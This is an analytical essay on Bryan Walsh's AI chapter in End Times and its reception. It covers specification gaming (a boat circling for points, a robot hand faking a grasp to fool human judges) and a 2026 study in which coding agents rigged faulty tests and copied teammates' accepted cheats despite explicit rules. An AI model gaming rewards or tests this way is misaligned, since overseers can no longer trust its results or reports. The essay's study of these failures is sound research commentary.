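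These cases go wrong in two ways. Midas and the designers of the happiness machine asked for the wrong thing, since gold and pleasant sensations were only part of what they wanted. The requests for paperclips and a proof were reasonable, but they left out everything else that people care about. Limiting the factory's output might not fix the problem, because an AI told to make exactly a million paperclips could never be completely certain that it had counted correctly. If it had no other goal, it could go on building better counting machines forever.

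### The boat race and the super-weapons

Walsh says that much simpler AI already behaves like this, and cites a list of examples that Krakovna compiled. In *Specification gaming examples in AI* (2018), Krakovna calls this behaviour specification gaming and defines it as finding a solution that literally satisfies the stated objective but doesn't do what the designer intended.

One of Walsh's two examples is a boat race, which OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes in detail. The researchers wanted a program to learn the game *CoastRunners*, in which the aim is to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress around it, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. The program learned by trial and error to raise its score. It found a lagoon where it could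 circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but the program still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

DeepMind (2020) identified the flaw in the reward. Rewards given along the way can change which behaviour is best unless they are "potential-based". In the simplest version, each position s has a value Φ(s), and a move from s to s′ earns Φ(s′) − Φ(s). The gains and losses then add up to zero on any route that returns to its starting point, but the targets in the lagoon gave a reward on every lap.

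OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented the circling. That is plausible, but programs can game human judges too. A copy of Krakovna's list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, includes a robot hand that was meant to learn to grasp an object from people's judgments of its attempts. Instead, the hand learned to move between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it.

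Walsh's other example is a mistake. He writes that AI players in the space game *Elite Dangerous* "learned" to make extraordinarily powerful weapons and used them to annihilate human players. He cites Kotaku UK's *Elite's AI Created Super Weapons and Started Hunting Players. Skynet is Here* (2016), whose first sentence attributes the weapons to "a bug". Frontier, which makes the game, announced in *NPC AI update* that a networking fault seemed to have merged the properties of different weapons.

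Mark Allen, a programmer at Frontier, gave the details in a post that appears in *Adjustment to NPC weapon configuration* (2016). Each weapon has a pointer to the place in the computer's memory that holds the data on how it fires. When control of a computer-run ship passed from one player's machine to another's, the pointer could end up at a different weapon's data. A railgun might then fire 12 shots like a shotgun. Allen also saw a huge plasma accelerator fire on every frame, like a beam laser. This was not specification gaming, because no program had learned anything or found a way to satisfy an objective.

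Krakovna's list includes the case as "Superweapons", but the entry in the later copy quotes Frontier's explanation. Walsh's general point still holds despite the error. In the AI Impacts interview, Krakovna called the evidence for specification gaming strong, with more than 70 examples.

### Cheating against explicit instructions

Unlike the boat-racing program, which nobody told in words to finish the race, today's AI agents receive instructions in words. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether they follow them. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. Across 17 experiments, 20,111 agents running on six leading models received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade the agents to tamper with the tests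 or to write code that singled out particular test inputs. An agent that could not do the task properly was to stop and explain why. In many of the experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' work. The table gives results for the model Vaid used most, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, first round, with an empty record | 33% |
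| Record shows only honest work | 4% |
| Record shows a teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| Record shows a cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| In a network of 256, with no cheating neighbour | 2% |
| In a network of 256, with at least one cheating neighbour | 44% |

Vaid traced the 33 percent to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents working in teams without it. Agents that copied an accepted cheat often wrote that its acceptance showed the method was allowed. Some of the cheating may therefore have come from misunderstanding what people wanted, as well as from disregarding it. Agents could also see in the record a method that worked, which helps explain why many copied rejected cheats.

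The effect varied greatly between models and did not always last. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the percentages don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary work.

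DeepMind saw something similar when it set 100 agents to work on 71 mathematical conjectures. In *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, Constantin (2026) reports that one agent found a way to exploit the grader and the trick spread in 27 minutes. All the agents were told not to cheat, but 14 percent did, and about a quarter reported the cheating. Walsh imagines a single machine with a single goal, but these results suggest that how a group of agents behaves can also depend on what they see one another get away with.

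### Knowing what people mean

Walsh explains such failures by saying that we can't expect even a superintelligent AI "to know what we mean, only what we say". This conflicts with his account of boxing, in which the AI instantly understands human psychology and finds each person's weak point. An AI that could do that would also know what people mean, including that Midas did not want his daughter turned to gold.

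The claim has also held up poorly. Today's language models learn from vast amounts of human writing and can often work out what a user meant from a badly worded request. A chatbot asked how to make a grandmother happy does not suggest electrodes. OpenAI now relies on this ability. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, introduces a new version of the company's public description of how its models should behave. It says that models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully meet the new standard, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report.

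But understanding a wish doesn't guarantee wanting to fulfil it. A confidence trickster may understand a victim's wishes perfectly. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about evolution, which favoured people who survived and reproduced but left them craving ice cream and crisps. Learning where the craving came from doesn't remove it. Similarly, training might produce an AI that knows exactly what its makers want and pursues something else. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version of the spec, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz grants that language models are good at "do what I mean" and that this helps, but doubts that it solves the problem.

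Walsh's argument is stronger if the AI understands what people mean but doesn't care. It then depends on whether training can instil motives as well as knowledge. Kraus gives a reason for hope, which is that engineers can pause training, test the results and make changes, whereas nobody could do this with evolution. Vaid's results are mixed. Most agents broke a rule they had in front of them once they saw a cheat accepted, but one company's model followed it every time.

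### Choosing values and conveying them

Alignment means making an AI's goals and behavior match what people want. Walsh writes that people must first decide which values the AI should have and then build them into it.

He illustrates the first part with a self-driving car that can avoid killing a pedestrian only by swerving and endangering its driver. Whom should it protect? Would the answer change if there were two pedestrians, or if the pedestrian were old and the driver young? This is a version of the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whom to save when someone must be harmed. Walsh notes that ethicists have debated it for decades without agreeing, and that a programmer will have to give the car an answer. He also worries about who the programmers are, citing a survey in which only 12 percent of AI engineers were women.

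People who disagree about hard cases like the trolley problem would still agree that an AI should not turn them into paperclips or cause the other disasters in Walsh's chapter. An AI could be unsure how to resolve the dilemma and still be safe, provided that it reliably respected what nearly everyone agrees on. It would still matter whose values decided the remaining cases, since a superintelligence could impose its answers on everyone.

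Walsh quotes Allison Duettmann, an AI safety researcher at the Foresight Institute, who asked him how we would communicate the right values, even if we knew them, to a system that shares neither intuition nor history with us. Language models have weakened part of this objection, because they learn from text that includes human history and moral argument. She also asked how to do it safely, which is still an open question. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, who later reviewed the book, told Walsh that once AIs reach a certain capacity, the outcome will depend on them whatever we do, so we should either never give them that capacity or make sure beforehand that they will use it well.

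Walsh offers one proposal for what an AI should aim at, Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition". The AI would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Walsh compares it to a best friend who sees past our words to what we mean. Such an AI would avoid Midas's problem, because he would not have wished for everything he touched to turn to gold if he had foreseen that his food would too.

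However, Yudkowsky's definition applies only where the extrapolation "converges rather than diverges", and nobody knows how often it would. Two people who disagree about the driver and the pedestrian may have all the facts but care about different things, and thinking faster might only sharpen their disagreement. The AI would then have to do nothing or follow some rule for settling disputes, and choosing that rule is another choice of values. People's wishes would probably at least converge on survival, which is what matters most for extinction, but that would not be enough to make the AI a friend who can make all our wishes come true.

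### A slim hope

Walsh ends the excerpt by calling a good outcome perhaps "a slim hope", and perhaps an impossible one. He was bleaker in the Princeton interview. He said that if superintelligence is possible, he did not see how anyone could control it, and he called doing so "almost out of the question". The remaining hopes were that nobody could build it or that people would choose not to, which he thought unlikely given the race to develop AI. Yet he ended the interview by saying he didn't think humanity was going extinct.

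The excerpt and the interview agree about control, which the excerpt says "seems impossible", but they differ about alignment. In the excerpt, Walsh treats shaping the AI's values beforehand as a separate task that might succeed. In the interview, he mentions AI ethics and AI control together and dismisses both. The excerpt is more careful, because an AI that wanted what we want would not need to be confined.

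Walsh also wants the attempt to succeed. He writes that one of the other threats will eventually destroy us unless we become much wiser. A superintelligence on our side could help defend us, and if AGI is impossible, we will have to manage without that help.

This is an argument for building aligned AI eventually, but not for hurrying. Suppose that waiting a century would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by d, and that an AI built now would have prevented other catastrophes with a total probability of r over that century. Waiting is safer if d is greater than r. For natural threats, r is only about 0.5 percent, even if every supereruption were fatal. Müller and Bostrom's least worried group put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 6 percent. If waiting cut that by just a tenth, d would be 0.6 percentage points, which is greater than r. Any case for hurrying has to come from nuclear war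 and engineered germs, for which nobody has a reliable value of r.

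## How the book was received and what Walsh wrote afterwards

Reviewers treated *End Times* as a general guide to disaster, and most recommended it, but few discussed these arguments about AI. Seth Baum, a researcher who studies global catastrophes, reviewed it for *Science* in September 2019 under the title "Preparing for the unthinkable" and called it an excellent general-purpose introduction in a crowded field. His expertise made him better placed than most to judge the book, but it quotes him, so he was hardly a neutral reader. *Nature* made it one of its five science picks of the week, and *Time*, Walsh's former employer, put it on its list of the best books of August.

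Kirkus Reviews (2019) called the book "fascinating and frightening" and thought Walsh was most compelling on how people could survive a catastrophe. Shelf Awareness (2019) wrote that he drew on his years at *Time* to "get the science right", even where the threats sound outlandish. That praise is too generous to the AI chapter, in which Walsh mistook a software bug for machine learning and mislabelled the dates in the survey of experts. Kirkus, Publishers Weekly, Science News and Open Letters Review did not mention either mistake.

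Deane Barker, in a later review on his own website, called the book "Entertaining, not particularly deep". This is closer to Baum's verdict than it sounds. The book covers eight threats and survival in 416 pages, an average of fewer than 50 pages per topic.

### Solutions and style

Reviewers disagreed about whether Walsh offers solutions. Publishers Weekly called the book "well-intentioned but unsatisfying" and found very few clear answers in it, only a vague "existential hope" that some would turn up. Science News thought the book stood out for its plans to counter each threat. Its reviewer liked the passages on capturing carbon dioxide from the air and practising asteroid deflection, but admitted that other schemes were fanciful. One would cool the magma under a supervolcano by drilling nearly ten kilometres down and injecting cold water, at a cost of about $3.5 billion. Walsh defends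 such ideas by saying they make people think beyond a human lifetime.

Both reviews are right, but about different chapters. The asteroid chapter describes a method that NASA went on to test, and even the magma scheme comes with a depth and a price. In the AI excerpt, Walsh uses "existential hope" to mean an AI that understands us as a best friend would, but nobody knows how to build one. He quotes Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who said that to program a friendly AI, we need only "capture the meaning of life", and Walsh adds, "No problem." Readers who wanted an answer about AI had reason to be disappointed, but nobody had a good one in 2019, and pretending to have one would have been worse.

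Reviewers also disagreed about the tone. Publishers Weekly warned that readers craving gloom would be disappointed. In 2019, San Francisco Book Review gave the book four stars out of five but called it "a bit of a nightmare factory" and found Walsh's tone rather dreary. Science News enjoyed the jokes, including one about a battered tarantula that Walsh came across at an insect food fair and still has nightmares about.

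Steve Donoghue, in Open Letters Review, found the style "by turns inviting and slightly irksome". He thought Walsh's mention of the faulty air conditioning in his rental car was a distraction in a book about thermonuclear war. He also objected to a passage that likens a nuclear blast to a halo around the head of a Renaissance painting of Christ, because paintings don't have heads.

Walsh's wording is sometimes careless in the AI excerpt too. He warns readers not to credit machines with human motives, but in the next paragraph he writes of the AI's "silicon soul". He also describes a superintelligence wiping out humanity as natural selection, although natural selection works on populations over many generations and he expects this encounter to be very brief.

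### What reviewers and editors made of the AI chapter

Kirkus did not mention AI. Publishers Weekly named it among the threats and noted that Walsh calls both AI and biotechnology "dual-use", meaning that people can use them for good or harm. Science News left it out of a list of six dangers Walsh considers among the greatest. MPR News' *Bryan Walsh on Doomsday and survival in 'End Times'* (2019) introduced him with questions about aliens, asteroids, disease and supervolcanoes. Walsh did not always put AI first either. Big Think's *Bryan Walsh* credits him with the view that supervolcanoes are the "single, biggest threat to the human race", which doesn't match the ranking he gave Princeton Alumni Weekly.

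Science News was interested in remedies and may have omitted AI because the AI chapter has so few. AI also seemed much less impressive in 2019. Walsh writes in the excerpt that anyone who lives with Alexa or tries to use Siri knows that AI for consumers is "at best, a work in progress".

Donoghue complained that Walsh's experts play down each threat as they describe it, so that the book both alarms and reassures its readers, like a cheesy horror film. He did mention AI, joking that it might have nightmarish powers, "but it wouldn't be so rude as to actually use ...".

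This is close to the opposite of what Walsh argues in the Literary Hub excerpt. He expects a superintelligence to remove people if they get in its way, and compares the encounter to a fist squashing a mosquito. He points out that people in films band together and defeat the machine only because a story has to give its heroes a fighting chance. Baum and Allison Duettmann, the two experts he interviewed for this part, offer no reassurance. The only reassurance is that superintelligence may never arrive. Walsh reports that many researchers think human-level AI is still far away and that superintelligence would take "an actual miracle".

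When International Policy Digest asked Walsh about alarmism, he said he had tried to make clear that most of the threats were very unlikely, especially in our lifetimes. Describing a threat while playing it down isn't necessarily evasive, because a disaster can be both terrible and improbable, and an honest writer has to say both. But Walsh had figures to support the claim of improbability for asteroids and had none for AI.

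Literary Hub exaggerated in the other direction with its headline, *If Planet Death Doesn't Get Us, an AI Superintelligence Most Certainly Will*. In the excerpt, Walsh writes that "no one knows" whether or when superintelligence will come. He is confident only about what would happen if one arrived with the wrong goal. The chance that superintelligence will kill us is the chance that somebody builds one, multiplied by the chance that it then kills everyone. A person who put these at 50 and 90 percent would get 45 percent, which is frightening but far from the certainty in the headline.

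The headline also contradicts the end of the excerpt, where Walsh hopes that a friendly superintelligence would help save us from the other threats. Editors usually write the headlines, so the mistake was probably not his. A Kotaku headline may have misled Walsh in the same way, since it attributed the super-weapons to AI while the article itself blamed a bug.

### COVID-19 and Walsh's move to Axios

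The coronavirus that causes COVID-19 appeared in China in December 2019, about four months after the book came out, and suddenly made its chapter on disease topical. Donoghue had already singled out that chapter as one of the most engaging, because disease is a tangible threat. He found nothing in the book more frightening than a flu virus "just 20% tougher than the ones we have now". If "tougher" means that each infection is 20 percent more likely to kill, 20 percent more people die. If it means that each patient infects 20 percent more people, the tenth round of infection produces about six times as many new cases (1.2^10 ≈ 6.2), provided nothing slows the virus down.

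Walsh was soon writing about the pandemic himself. He was still editing OneZero in November 2019, and then became Future Correspondent at the news site Axios. Axios (2020) relaunched its newsletter about the future on 26 February under a new writer, unnamed but almost certainly Walsh. A month later, Axios published *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020), about Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. Its writer mentions having found it depressing to work on a similar book, which suggests that Walsh wrote this too.

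Walsh had doubted that a natural germ could kill everyone, and Ord told Axios that COVID-19 was not a plausible existential threat. The virus reached nearly every country but killed well under 1 percent of humanity. This fits Walsh's view that germs that spread easily seldom kill, but one pandemic can't establish that as a rule, and smallpox spread well between people while killing about three in ten of those it infected.

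The pandemic gives less support to Walsh's explanation of why people neglect such risks. He argued that people ignore extinction because nobody has lived through anything like it. But most governments were unprepared for the pandemic even though many people had lived through an epidemic and experts had predicted a pandemic. Ord's explanation fits better. He said that people learn by trial and error only while they can "still feel the sting of the last error", within a few elections or at most a few generations. If he is right, the effect of even a direct warning fades. Fortunately, the search for asteroids became a permanent programme before people forgot the comet that struck Jupiter in 1994.

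A disease can also do enormous damage without coming close to causing extinction. The February newsletter noted that SARS killed fewer than 1,000 people but cost the world economy an estimated $40 billion. Donoghue's review puts the cost at $80 billion, so these estimates are rough. Analysts at Oxford Economics were already warning that an international coronavirus outbreak could cost more than $1 trillion.

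The same newsletter followed up the book's worry about engineered viruses. A laboratory in North Carolina had ordered custom-made DNA to build the coronavirus from its published genetic code, without waiting for a sample from a patient. This would speed up research, but it also meant that nobody could ever be sure of having eliminated a dangerous virus. A group of DNA suppliers screened orders for dangerous sequences, but it covered only 80 percent of the world market, so determined attackers could order from other suppliers. The writer added that the main protection was the considerable skill and money still needed to make a virus from scratch.

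### Walsh on AI after 2019

The February 2020 newsletter also discussed AI, mostly as something people might misuse. It pointed out that the machine-learning methods that help researchers discover antibiotics also underlie autonomous weapons. It argued that the best time to control a technology is before it matures, a point Walsh also makes about superintelligence in the excerpt.

The newsletter cited a Pew survey in which 82 percent of respondents thought that robots and computers would definitely or probably do much of today's human work by 2050, but called such fears "likely overblown". That judgement is hard to reconcile with the expert survey Walsh cited in *End Times*, whose median respondent gave human-level machines a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2040. Employers might be slow to adopt such machines, but they would have ten years to do so. If Walsh wrote the newsletter, he apparently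 didn't expect AGI soon, even though he thought it worth preparing for.

Axios' *The world needs a chief risk officer* (2021), probably also by Walsh, called superintelligence "an existential risk by itself" and did not repeat Walsh's caveat from the Princeton interview that it might be impossible. It gave more space to nearer dangers, such as ransomware attacks that AI could make worse and weapons that choose their own targets.

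The article contrasted AI and biotechnology with nuclear weapons, which fewer than ten countries had built in 75 years. It said the newer technologies are harder to control mainly because they are dual-use. But nuclear technology is dual-use too, since it runs power stations. A better explanation, which the article also mentioned, is that nuclear bombs are very difficult to make. Private companies also do much of the research on AI, so a treaty between governments would not cover that research unless the governments regulated the companies too.

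Most of the remedies in the article came from *Future Proof*, a report by Ord and others for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain. They wanted governments to set aside a share of national income for extreme risks, as NATO members do for defence, and to appoint chief risk officers to look for ways government policies could go badly wrong. The article also suggested a global treaty on risks to humanity's future. It ended hopefully, with the line that if people put the bullet in the gun, they can take it out.

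That can be consistent with what Walsh said in 2019, though it sounds like a change. He said then that controlling a superintelligence was almost out of the question, but he was talking about people controlling a machine that already existed, while the article was about governments controlling a technology. Someone who thinks such a machine would be impossible to control could still think governments should try to control the technology, and would have even more reason to think so.

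Walsh later became editor of Future Perfect, a Vox section about policies and technologies that could make the future better. The Axios articles appeared before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so they don't include his opinion of it.

### The AI chapter after ChatGPT

Barker wrote that Walsh "had no idea what was coming", referring to COVID-19 and the recent advances in AI. This is unfair about disease, which Walsh had reported on since SARS and given its own chapter. It is fairer about AI, because he did not foresee that programs would be able to hold a conversation on almost any subject within a few years. The excerpt ends by quoting Sam Altman, who called getting AI right "the most important problem in the world". Walsh introduces Altman, who was less well known then, as a Silicon Valley venture capitalist, though he was already running OpenAI when the book appeared.

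Reviewers would also find it harder to pass over the chapter. In September 2026 a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and accused the company and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within ten years at more than 10 percent, according to *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026). In October *Time*, Walsh's old magazine, published *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026), in which the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving put the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50 percent. Hubinger's figure covers a single decade and Irving's has no stated deadline, so the two may disagree less than they appear to. Both figures are personal judgments, and nobody can check them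 against a record of past cases.

Franzen is less worried about AI killing everyone than about people using it to oppress, hurt and kill one another. His concern is closer to the Axios articles than to Walsh's chapter, where the danger is a machine that nobody can stop. Governments could reduce misuse by restricting who may run a powerful AI, but those restrictions would not help much if the AI disobeyed the people allowed to run it.
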